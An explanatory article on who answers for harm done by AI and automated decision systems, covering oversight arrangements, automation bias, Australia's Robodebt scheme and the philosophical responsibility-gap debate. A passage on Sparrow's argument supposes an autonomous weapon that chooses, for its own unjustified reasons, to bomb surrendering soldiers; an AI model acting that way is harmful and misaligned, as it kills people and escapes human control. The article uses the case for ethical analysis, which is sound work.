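# Who is accountable for harm done by AI systems, and whether more human oversight prevents it

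## Accountability, human oversight and automation bias defined

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) and simpler software to decide, or help staff decide, who receives a benefit, what a scan shows, who gets a loan and whom to interview. Some of these decisions are wrong and do serious harm. One view is that the people who designed the system and put it to use must answer for such harm, because it results from their choices. A common remedy is to have a person check the system's output before it takes effect. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists argue about both the view and the remedy, and part of the difficulty is that "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" overlap in ordinary speech.

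A benefits office runs software that compares the earnings claimants report with the wages their employers file with the tax authority. Anna works part-time in a bakery, claims help with her rent and reports her earnings correctly. In March the bakery files two months' wages under a single month. The software finds a mismatch, scores her claim as probable fraud and queues it for a caseworker, who sees a red label and a high score and approves a suspension in under a minute. Anna's payments stop for eleven weeks and she falls behind on her rent.

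### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Several people helped cause the suspension. The bakery's bookkeeper misfiled the wages, a programmer wrote a rule that made no allowance for late filing, and the caseworker clicked to approve it. This does not by itself show that any of them was at fault. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, illustrates the difference between causing harm and being to blame for it with the example of a broken vase. Someone who is knocked into the vase by a running child helped break it but is not to blame, and neither is someone who opens a door onto a vase that nobody could have expected to be there.

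**Blameworthiness** means being a fair target of moral blame, and philosophers usually tie it to control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three common conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, an ability to know and consider the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The knowledge condition also covers what the person could reasonably have been expected to know, so carelessness can deserve blame. The caseworker deserves some blame if she had Anna's payslips on her screen and didn't look at them. She deserves much less if the screen showed only a score and the office had told her that the software was nearly always right.

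**Accountability** is the duty to explain what was done, accept judgement on it and bear any consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, court, auditor, journalist or superior. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor need not face consequences in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Bovens also separates accountability from transparency. An agency that posts its error rates on a website is being transparent, even if nobody has the job of examining them. Its head becomes accountable when an ombudsman or a parliamentary committee can question her and find her explanation inadequate, with possible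 consequences for her.

People can owe an account of a harm they are not to blame for. In another of Duff's examples, a driver runs into a parked car when their well-maintained steering suddenly fails. The car's owner cannot fairly blame the driver but can fairly expect an explanation, and could criticise a driver who shrugged and walked off. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) extend this idea to organisations in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. They argue that blameworthiness is almost always enough to make someone accountable, but isn't required. A company officer or a government buyer of software may have to answer for a harm because of their place in the hierarchy, their ability to explain or their means to pay. Anna can therefore demand an account from an agency head who has never heard of her.

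**Liability** is the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it. Much of it comes from tort law, which lets people claim a remedy from those who have wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* distinguishes two kinds of duty. Drivers have a duty not to injure others carelessly, so a victim has to show fault. People who blast with dynamite have a duty not to injure others at all, and must pay for injuries however careful they were, which lawyers call strict liability. Strict liability exists in criminal law too. Duff cites the English offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters, which a person can commit without knowing, or having any reason to know, that it was happening. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust because they separate punishment from blame. People can also deserve blame without being criminally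 liable. Someone who breaks a vase through mere inattention deserves some blame but is not guilty of criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness.

People who aren't lawyers make this distinction too. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more. In Anna's case, the agency might owe her the missed payments, and perhaps damages, even if none of its staff had been careless. Whether the software company owed anyone anything would depend on its contract and local law.

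### The people behind the decision

Liability can be settled by finding one person to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum saw this as a weakness, because everyone else then escapes responsibility. Accountability, as she understood it, applies to everyone connected with the outcome, which in the benefits office means at least five people.

| Person | What they could know | What they could change |
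|---|---|---|
| Developer, who built the scoring model | How often the model flagged honest claimants in tests | The model, and what it displays beside a score |
| Supplier, who fitted it to the office's records | That employers sometimes file wages late or in lumps | The data link, and the score at which a claim enters the queue |
| Agency head, who bought it | What testing the agency demanded, and how many appeals succeed | Whether to use it at all, and whether payments continue during a check |
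| Manager, who runs the team | How many cases each caseworker handles, and how often they disagree with the software | Targets, time per case, and how the office treats staff who disagree |
| Caseworker, who approves the suspension | Anna's file, and Anna's side of the story if she telephones | This one decision |

Three of these roles recur wherever organisations use AI. The developer builds the system. The deployer, here the agency acting through its head and managers, uses it on real cases. A reviewer, such as the caseworker, checks, approves or can change individual outputs. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the output.

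The caseworker was best placed to discover that Anna was innocent, but had the least power over what had gone wrong. The developer could have fixed the rule for every claimant, but made the relevant choices long before Anna applied and would never see her file. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to establish who was responsible for what, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

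Job titles can also overstate what a person is able to do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes a system that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff were supposed to validate debt notices before they went out. Many approved them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Managers can therefore largely determine whether anyone checks a system's output,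 even if they never use the system themselves.

### In, on and over the loop

Human oversight is the supervision of an AI system's outputs by people able to intervene. The EDPS adds that these people must actively monitor the system and evaluate its decisions, and it focuses on oversight in real time, while someone can still stop an output from taking effect. The three usual arrangements are named for where the person stands in relation to a "loop". Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Let Me Take Over* that the word may come from control theory, the study of machines that continually measure and adjust their own state.

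With a person *in the loop*, no output takes effect until someone approves it, as in Anna's office. This gives every case a chance of correction but creates a bottleneck. Methnani and colleagues note that the person may still lack the information or options to influence each decision.

A person *on the loop* monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. The software would suspend payments by itself while a supervisor watched the cases and could halt it, much as one worker can watch over several assembly robots. This saves labour, but the supervisor has to keep track of what the system is doing and judge realistically how far to trust it. A supervisor who trusts it too much will hardly ever step in, while one who trusts it too little will step in so often that the work suffers.

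The third position is *over the loop*, which Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. A board might decide how many false accusations it will tolerate per thousand claims and check the figures every month. That can work at almost any volume, but Anna's case would appear in those figures late and only as one more false accusation in the count, if at all. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use the term "human-in-command" for a similar role. An office can also combine the three positions, for example by requiring approval for large suspensions, monitoring small ones and auditing all of them every quarter.

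Institutional oversight is public or organisational scrutiny of whether and how a system should be used. A legislature might ask whether the state should score benefit claimants for fraud, and an auditor might ask whether the agency tested the software before buying it. A caseworker who can only choose "approve" or "reject" cannot raise either question.

### Automation bias and automation neglect

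A reviewer is only useful if they give the machine's output roughly the weight it deserves. **Automation bias** is giving it too much weight, and so checking less or following the machine when it is wrong. It produces two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver changes lanes without looking because the blind-spot light is off, and misses a motorcycle alongside. A *commission error* is following wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "no through road" sign. Anna's caseworker made a commission error. Approving a fraudulent claim because it had no red label would have been an omission error.

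**Automation neglect** is the opposite of automation bias: giving a system's output less weight than it deserves. After a run of false alarms, for example, a caseworker might dismiss the next flag without reading it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "automation bias" for both excessive and insufficient reliance, but separate names are useful because correcting the first means relying on the system less, while correcting the second means relying on it more.

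Suppose the software flags 100 claims and is right about 90 of them. A caseworker who approves every flag without reading it makes ten wrong decisions. A second caseworker, also without reading, rejects every other flag. If the wrong flags are split evenly between the two halves, this caseworker approves five bad flags and rejects 45 good ones, making 50 wrong decisions despite looking more independent. The office needs someone who can tell the wrong flags from the right ones, and neither a high rate of agreement nor a high rate of override shows that it has such a person. An audit cited by EDPS found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, which could mean that officers deferred to it blindly or that they checked carefully and found it usually right.

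### Who should answer, and what would have prevented it

Anna's case leaves open who should answer for the harm and whether more human involvement would have prevented it. The first question depends on what people owed her, what they knew and controlled, and what positions they held. Answering the second means working out what would have happened under a different arrangement, which requires evidence of how reviewers actually behave.

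People can be accountable for an AI system without approving everything it does, though it is easy to assume that the first requires the second. Even if everyone agreed that the agency head was accountable, a second caseworker who saw the same red label and had the same minute to spend on it might still have clicked the same button. Correcting the wage data would have spared Anna without any reviewer.

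It also does not follow that a reviewer who could have prevented a harm is accountable for it. A less hurried reviewer might have telephoned the bakery, which is a reason to want such reviewers, but that does not make the reviewer answerable for the rule, the data link and the targets. Darapaneni and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI agent (a system that takes sequences of actions towards a goal, often without approval of each one) proposes freezing borrowers' accounts and a human reviews about three hundred proposals a day. They argue that the reviewer is a control the lender has installed and that the lender remains accountable for the frozen accounts, though they acknowledge that no court has yet divided responsibility between lender and reviewer. EDPS also separates prevention from accountability, stating that adding a person does not by itself ensure better outcomes and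 should not serve to deflect accountability.

The answers can still affect each other. Nissenbaum valued accountability partly because people who expect to answer for failures have a reason to build more reliable systems, which could reduce harm even without a human reviewer. But a badly placed reviewer may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The office could then discipline the reviewer, but claimants like Anna would be no safer.

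## The view that people remain accountable for what AI systems do

Before Anna's caseworker ever saw a red label, other people had decided that there would be one, what would trigger it and how long she would have to look at it. Those who think that people remain accountable for AI systems build their case on decisions like these. The argument runs as follows:

1. People choose what a system is for, which data it uses, what objective it pursues, the threshold at which it acts, when it goes into service and how many staff work alongside it.
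2. These choices cause the harm, or permit it.
3. Only people and organisations can explain themselves, suffer a sanction and make amends.
4. Accountability for the harm therefore stays with people and organisations.

### The premises

The first premise also covers systems that learn from data, because someone picks the examples and the objective (the quantity that training pushes the system to increase). A single setting can have a large effect. Suppose the benefits software gives each of 1,000 claims a fraud score from 0 to 100. With the threshold at 80, it flags 40 fraudulent claims and 10 honest ones. With the threshold at 60, it flags 45 fraudulent claims and 60 honest ones. Lowering the threshold catches 5 more frauds and suspends 50 more honest claims like Anna's, and whoever lowers it has decided that this trade is acceptable.

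The second premise includes omissions. An agency that switches the software on, knowing that employers sometimes file wages late, has permitted the suspensions that follow, even though it didn't misfile anyone's wages. This is still only a claim about causes, so defenders of the argument need something more before they can blame anyone.

The third premise is that an AI system cannot answer for a harm. The software could print the factors that raised Anna's score, but it has no job to lose and no money to repay her with. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* concludes that obligations have to attach to institutional roles, because the system that produced an output cannot answer for it. However, the computer scientist Thomas Hellström has suggested that robots able to learn might respond to praise and blame, so blaming them could deter bad behaviour.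 The philosopher Deborah Johnson replies in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) that this shows only that people would be inclined to treat robots as responsible.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these three premises. Even if only people can answer for harm, it could be that nobody has to, just as nobody has to answer for an earthquake. The argument also needs the claim that when people choose to use something dangerous, somebody owes its victims an account. Much of the philosophical work on this view is an attempt to support that claim, or to explain why people so often escape this obligation in practice.

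### Nissenbaum, Johnson and Bryson

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum argued that four barriers were weakening accountability in computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them. The first barrier is the problem of many hands. Teams and companies build most software, so it is hard to hold any one person responsible. The second is that developers who regard bugs as unavoidable feel no need to explain any particular one. The third is that people blame the computer, as when a clerk tells a tenant that "the system" stopped her rent. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a software company keeps the rights to its product but uses licence terms to disclaim responsibility for damage.

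Nissenbaum's barriers make it harder to hold people to account, but they don't show that nobody is accountable. Most of them are habits or contract terms, which people could change. For example, hospitals are now arguing about indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's losses from legal claims. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, has published a liability framework that targets vendors' use of these clauses. The problem of many hands is harder to remove, because one person can't build a large system alone.

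Johnson starts from the business ethicist Richard De George's claim that only those who build, program, run, own or manage computers can be morally responsible for the results. She defends it against Andreas Matthias's "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody may have enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for it. Her main argument is that people can decide to use a machine nobody can fully understand or control without also deciding that nobody will answer for what it does. For example, a city could license driverless cars even though their engineers can't predict every move, and still require the manufacturer to account for each crash.

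Johnson adds that machines of this kind are not inevitable. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build, and their interests conflict. Her example is a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense, which suggested putting less effort into making robots autonomous and more into making robots that support human decisions. She concludes that if a responsibility gap appears, it will be "the result of human choices".

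This shows that a society can always appoint someone to answer for harm, but not that the appointment would be fair, which was Matthias's worry. Johnson points to existing practices in which people answer for outcomes they couldn't control, and to the view that engineers take on responsibility for dangerous products as part of their profession. Like Nissenbaum, she also thinks that keeping humans responsible puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe. But she concedes that people could one day accept robots that nobody understands or answers for. Her conclusion is therefore that people remain accountable only as long as they keep up the laws, professional codes and expectations that make them so.

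The computer scientist Joanna Bryson bases her view on the fact that people make and own AI systems. In a 2010 essay she argued that people determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying how it acquires its intelligence. On this view, letting a machine learn is a design choice, so its makers can't use the learning as an excuse for not explaining what the machine does. In 2017 Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed making AI systems legal persons, partly because companies could then use the systems to shield themselves from liability. Bryson's argument about design choices is strongest where a company chose a method knowing that it couldn't predict the results. It is less helpful for deciding which of the hundreds of people at the company and its customers should give the explanation.

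### Robodebt, decision by decision

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a division by 26 rather than machine learning, which makes the human choices behind it unusually easy to see. Between 2016 and 2019 the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), and many of them did not owe the money. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on its investigation of six people involved, reconstructs the decisions from emails, drafts and testimony.

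The legislation required officials to assess a benefit recipient's earnings fortnight by fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments, instead took each person's annual income figure from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A shop worker might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose her job, and truthfully report no earnings during the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefits. Her annual income of $13,000 averages to $500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

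This can happen without any malfunction. Anyone with irregular work is at risk, and people with irregular work often need benefits. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in 2021 that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior public servants in charge. DHS also had its own figures. In November 2014, an official tried averaging on records from 2010–11, and 94% of the cases came out as overpayments. A December planning document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. DHS couldn't tell from these figures which debts were false, but they gave it a reason to find out before sending any letters.

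Under the older process, a compliance officer would usually contact the recipient and seek information from others, such as the employer. Officers averaged someone's income only if they still couldn't find enough information. This was slow. DHS could handle about 30,000 of the highest-risk reviews a year, but the tax data showed possible discrepancies for 260,000 people in 2013–14 alone. In November 2014 a DHS manager proposed calculating debts automatically "without verification from employers", and a more senior colleague guessed that the savings would approach A$1 billion over four years. Recipients would get a chance to correct the figures, but if they didn't, the averaged income would stand.

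The officials had considered the risk of false debts. That July, a DHS lawyer raised concerns about accuracy and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. An official working on the proposal replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Another official later testified that, after many conversations with the lawyers, the consensus was that internal reviews and appeals would deal with the risk. In other words, DHS expected some of the debts to be wrong and left it to the people receiving them to find the mistakes, which sometimes involved wages from five years earlier.

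A second department, Social Services (DSS), was in charge of benefits policy. On 7 November 2014, one of its acting directors advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, that the resulting debts could be legally wrong, and that he couldn't see how the government would defend them in court. DSS also sought legal advice, but JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that this advice remained in draft. A month later, DHS officials filled in a checklist for their own proposal, ticking "yes" to having assessed the legal risk and "no" to needing new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that they had consulted a DHS lawyer about either answer.

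The investigators concluded that in February 2015 Mark Withnell of DHS told DSS officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging, and that he deleted the reference to averaging from the text. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

By the end of 2016 the press and the public were questioning whether the debts were accurate and legal. DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 while the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into it. Serena Wilson of DSS misled that investigation, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In April the Ombudsman decided that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS resumed it. It ended only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, told reporters that in 2017 the government took A$11,500 from her bank account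 overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, then examined what individual office-holders had done. It referred six of them to the anti-corruption body, which in March 2026 reached its own conclusions on the narrower question of whether they had acted corruptly.

| Office | Inquiry's finding, 2023 | Corruption finding, 2026 |
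|---|---|---|
| Minister for Social Services (Scott Morrison) | Allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice on legislation had changed | Not corrupt |
| Head of DHS (Kathryn Campbell) | Was knowingly involved in misleading a Cabinet committee, and later acted to keep the illegality from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Chief counsel, DHS (Annette Musolino) | Dishonestly held back advice that averaging was unlawful | Not corrupt |
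| General manager for business integrity, DHS (Mark Withnell) | Helped word a proposal that left averaging out, knowing of the legal problem | Corrupt: intentionally misled DSS officials |
| Deputy secretary, DSS (Serena Wilson) | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Senior public servant, DSS (Catherine Halbert) | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |

Robodebt strongly supports the first two premises. People chose the formula, removed the check that would have caught many of its errors, and had received written warnings about its accuracy and legality. But it is an easy case for the argument, because the formula was simple enough to test by hand, and a learning system's behavior can be much harder to foresee.

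### Many hands

Two official bodies spent years investigating Robodebt, with the power to demand documents and question witnesses, and still disagreed about most of the people they examined. Tracing a harm back to human choices identifies the people who contributed to it, but doesn't establish which of them are accountable, or for how much.

One problem was that each person relied on somebody else. The minister relied on the departments, and the Ombudsman relied on what DSS disclosed. Wilson at first relied on DHS's assurance that it wouldn't use averaging. Two of the DHS officials who developed the scheme honestly believed that it differed little from the old last-resort practice, and both investigations accepted that their belief was sincere.

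Asking what would have happened without a given person's contribution doesn't always help either. If an official had refused to draft the proposal, a colleague might have drafted it, which would seem to excuse them both. But if any one of several people could have stopped the scheme by speaking up, they all made a difference, including some whose part was tiny. Sometimes the test identifies one important failure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it very likely that competent independent legal advice would have stopped Cabinet's committee from approving the scheme without new legislation. But many people could have asked for that advice, and each could assume that someone else had.

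Clinicians using AI describe something similar. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* found that participants were unsure who would be accountable if an AI-influenced decision harmed a patient. It could be the clinician who accepted the recommendation, the hospital, the developer, the regulator or the wider health system. Participants thought responsibility still existed but had become harder to locate.

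### Duties attached to a role

One reply is to ask whose job it was to prevent the harm, rather than whose action did the most damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits John Ladd with a "positive" account of this kind, which focuses on identifying and fulfilling the duties that come with roles and relationships. Even if the head of Anna's agency had never heard of late wage filings, she could still have had a duty to make sure that someone tested the software on honest claims, and she must answer for it if nobody did.

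Morrison's case shows that a minister can be accountable without being personally to blame. The 2023 inquiry relied on Cabinet rules that make ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of advice given under their names, and it concluded that he should have asked why DSS had apparently reversed its position. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he was not corrupt and was not personally at fault for relying on departmental advice. It noted that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in a single submission, and that ministers considered such submissions over several weeks in meetings lasting four to six hours. But it also acknowledged that a minister answers to Cabinet for the department's failings whether or not he is personally at fault.

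Campbell's record is similar. The New Daily (2024) reports that a public service inquiry in 2024 found she had committed 12 breaches, including failing to seek legal advice, failing to inform the responsible minister and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. Investigators could establish these failures in running a department without showing corruption, so the later finding in her favour on corruption doesn't contradict them. Organisations can also owe more than any individual could pay. In 2020 the Australian government agreed to a A$1.8 billion settlement of repayments and compensation, far beyond the means of anyone in the table.

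Still, a duty to answer means little if those who fail in it face no consequences. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak. Both had already retired from the public service. De Somerville told reporters that Australians shouldn't be surprised to see officials avoid accountability, "because that's the culture we're breeding". She has a point, since accountability in Bovens's sense requires that consequences be possible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended letting the public service commissioner investigate agency heads and make disciplinary declarations against them even after they have left the job.

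It also recommended replacing the vague expectation that someone would check the law with definite tasks. Every new policy proposal should state whether it needs new legislation, include any legal advice on that point, and say whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. The government had adopted these rules by February 2026. Under them, an official who leaves out the advice has broken a rule, and investigators no longer have to work out what each person knew.

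Hospitals are now considering the same approach for AI. In *Beyond the algorithm* (November 2026), Agyei described an "accountability vacuum" in clinical AI, where the duties to design, buy, validate, deploy, monitor and correct these systems are not clearly assigned or not consistently carried out. Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, proposes a framework that identifies who is responsible across the system's life and sets out arrangements for monitoring it, investigating incidents, informing patients and giving them redress. The framework draws on cases including IBM's Watson for Oncology and a risk algorithm that relied on healthcare costs and put Black patients at a disadvantage.

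*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* suggests a way to enforce such an arrangement. Before switching a system on, a hospital would need a document naming who is responsible for developing the model, connecting it to hospital records, testing it on local patients, monitoring it, training users and reviewing incidents, and who has the authority to suspend it. For example, a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might begin to miss patients after the hospital's laboratory changes how it reports a blood test. Even if nobody foresaw that problem, the document might name a monitoring lead who was supposed to compare warnings with actual cases every month. If she hadn't done so since spring, the patients' families would know whom to question first. If she had reported the misses and the person with authority to suspend the model ignored her, the document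 would identify that person too.

The AMA also wants to divide duties between doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. It argues that doctors shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by clinical AI when much of the system's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this position, but the principle is sound because giving people a duty they can't carry out doesn't protect anyone.

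These are proposals, and Agyei says explicitly that the law does not already impose every duty in the framework. They could also reproduce the old problem, because a vendor with more bargaining power than a small hospital might write the document so that most of the duties fall on the hospital. A list of duties also has limits even when everyone agrees to it in good faith. Suppose the developer tested the sepsis model properly, the hospital checked it every month, the doctors used it as instructed, and it failed on a kind of patient that no reasonable test would have included. The hospital and the developer would still owe the family an explanation, but that explanation might be that everyone had done their job.

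## The view that some harms by learning systems are no one's fault

Harm can be nobody's fault, as in the sepsis example, and medicines and bridges sometimes cause harm of this kind too. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would make such harm common, because the people who build and run them can't know what they will do. This is the "responsibility gap" that Johnson was replying to.

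### From knowledge and control to a gap

Matthias starts from the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine tells buyers what it will do, and that knowledge gives them control over it. For example, if you burn your house down with a candle that burned normally, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

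Under this rule, sometimes no one is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, and the signals take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole and is lost. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Now suppose the vehicle steers itself. It films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to predict how hard similar-looking ground will be to cross. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say that he didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered after landing.

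Matthias thinks the problem grows as programming methods change. In a conventional program, someone writes every line and can find and fix any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its developers can only test it and watch what it does. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, often while it is already in service. His example is lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. They have to try some patterns that turn out worse to find better ones, so their makers must permit errors. One day an executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait.

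He therefore concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible. Society can either stop using such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do. He considers the first option unrealistic because simpler programs can't do the same work. He also doesn't expect human supervision to help. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. The system would be unnecessary if a pathologist could check every result.

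In one footnote, he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it failed to warn buyers of the dangers. In another, he rejects the reply that manufacturers can predict errors statistically, because knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines a pilotless aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction or targeting error. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

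Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong targets. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that this might happen, the army accepted the risk. And if the weapon has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for existing weapons that miss, as they are for artillery shells that land off target. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine whom it attacks. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us as human suffering does.

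He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to answer for what they do. Unlike Matthias, he thinks society should not accept this gap in responsibility. He argues that using these weapons would be wrong because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, which is the least respect owed to the enemy and their families.

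### Choosing to take the risk

Many critics reply that this overlooks the decision to release the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car at that moment or predict when the seizure would come, but she knew she might have one and chose to drive. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows it may kill civilians.

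Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, report a version of this reply from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who argues that a commander without control over a harm can still control the risk of it. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, also argues that partial or indirect control is enough for responsibility. He compares a driver who was secretly drugged with one who chose to get drunk. Neither can control the car when it hits a pedestrian, but only the drunk driver could have foreseen the danger, so only he deserves blame.

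These examples refute the claim that people must control a machine at the moment it does harm to be responsible for it, but they don't show that everyone who knowingly takes a risk is to blame for the result. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that people who go on holiday know they might be mugged, but aren't responsible if it happens. This is a poor comparison, because holidaymakers risk only their own safety, while a hospital or an army puts other people at risk. Khomkhunsorn's example of an attentive driver is better. She keeps to the speed limit but hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. She knew that driving sometimes kills people, but she isn't to blame, because the risk was reasonable and she drove carefully.

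Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use negligence to answer Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't quite competent to do it is negligent, as when someone lets a learner drive alone. Commanders and politicians are likewise negligent if they send out a weapon that isn't quite competent to choose targets.

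Simpson and Müller accept, however, that some harms are nobody's fault. Every engineered system has a "tolerance level", meaning how reliable it ought to be, given its value, the cost of making it safer and who bears the risk. An engineer who puts too much sand in a bridge's concrete is responsible if it falls, but nobody is responsible if the bridge met the proper standard and a flood of a size expected once in 300 years destroys it. A single case may not show whether a drug met its standard. If society decides that a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000, only figures from many patients can show whether the drug stays within that limit. If it does and one patient still hallucinates, they consider the company responsible, because it knowingly sells something that can do harm, but not blameworthy.

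Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes an answer to a question still in dispute. Engineers roughly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but there is no such agreement for AI. They also worry that a standard based on what is technically feasible would leave engineers to decide how much risk the public should bear. Both points are fair, because without agreed standards it is hard to judge any negligence that isn't gross.

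### One tool in two hospitals

Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a tool that ranks patients by urgency and updates itself every night based on earlier patients' outcomes. During a flu outbreak, hundreds of breathless patients go home safely, and the tool starts ranking breathless patients as less urgent. Rosa arrives short of breath, with a blood clot in her lung. The tool ranks her 19th out of 23, and she dies after waiting four hours.

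In one version of the story, the hospital had spent nine months comparing the tool with its triage nurses before relying on it. The tool ranked 6 in every 1,000 urgent patients too low, while the nurses ranked 11 too low. Staff checked its rankings against patients' outcomes every Friday and could restore an earlier version at any time. The harmful update ran on a Tuesday night and Rosa arrived on Wednesday. The staff found the problem on Friday and reversed the update.

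In the other version, managers wanted the tool running before winter. They tested it for two weeks on another hospital's records and ignored the developer's advice to check its rankings regularly. By the time Rosa arrived, the tool had been ranking breathless patients too low for three weeks.

Nobody in either hospital could have predicted that the tool would fail Rosa that day. If responsibility requires being able to predict the particular failure, no one is responsible for either death. But the hasty managers are clearly to blame. They knew that the tool could learn something harmful, they knew how to look for it, and a weekly check would probably have saved her. Matthias could agree that they were negligent, but he would then have to accept that people can be responsible for a harm even if they couldn't have predicted the particular case.

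The careful hospital also knew that the tool would rank some urgent patients too low, and roughly how many. If foreseeing that kind of harm were enough for blame, its staff would be to blame too, and so would anyone who had kept the less accurate nurses. More plausibly, foreseeing a kind of harm gives people a duty to take reasonable precautions, and they are to blame if they don't. A tool that changes every night arguably needs checking every morning, in which case the careful hospital wasn't careful enough. But if weekly checks were reasonable, Rosa's death there was nobody's fault, although the hospital still owes her family an explanation and, under strict liability, might owe them money.

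### How much someone has to foresee

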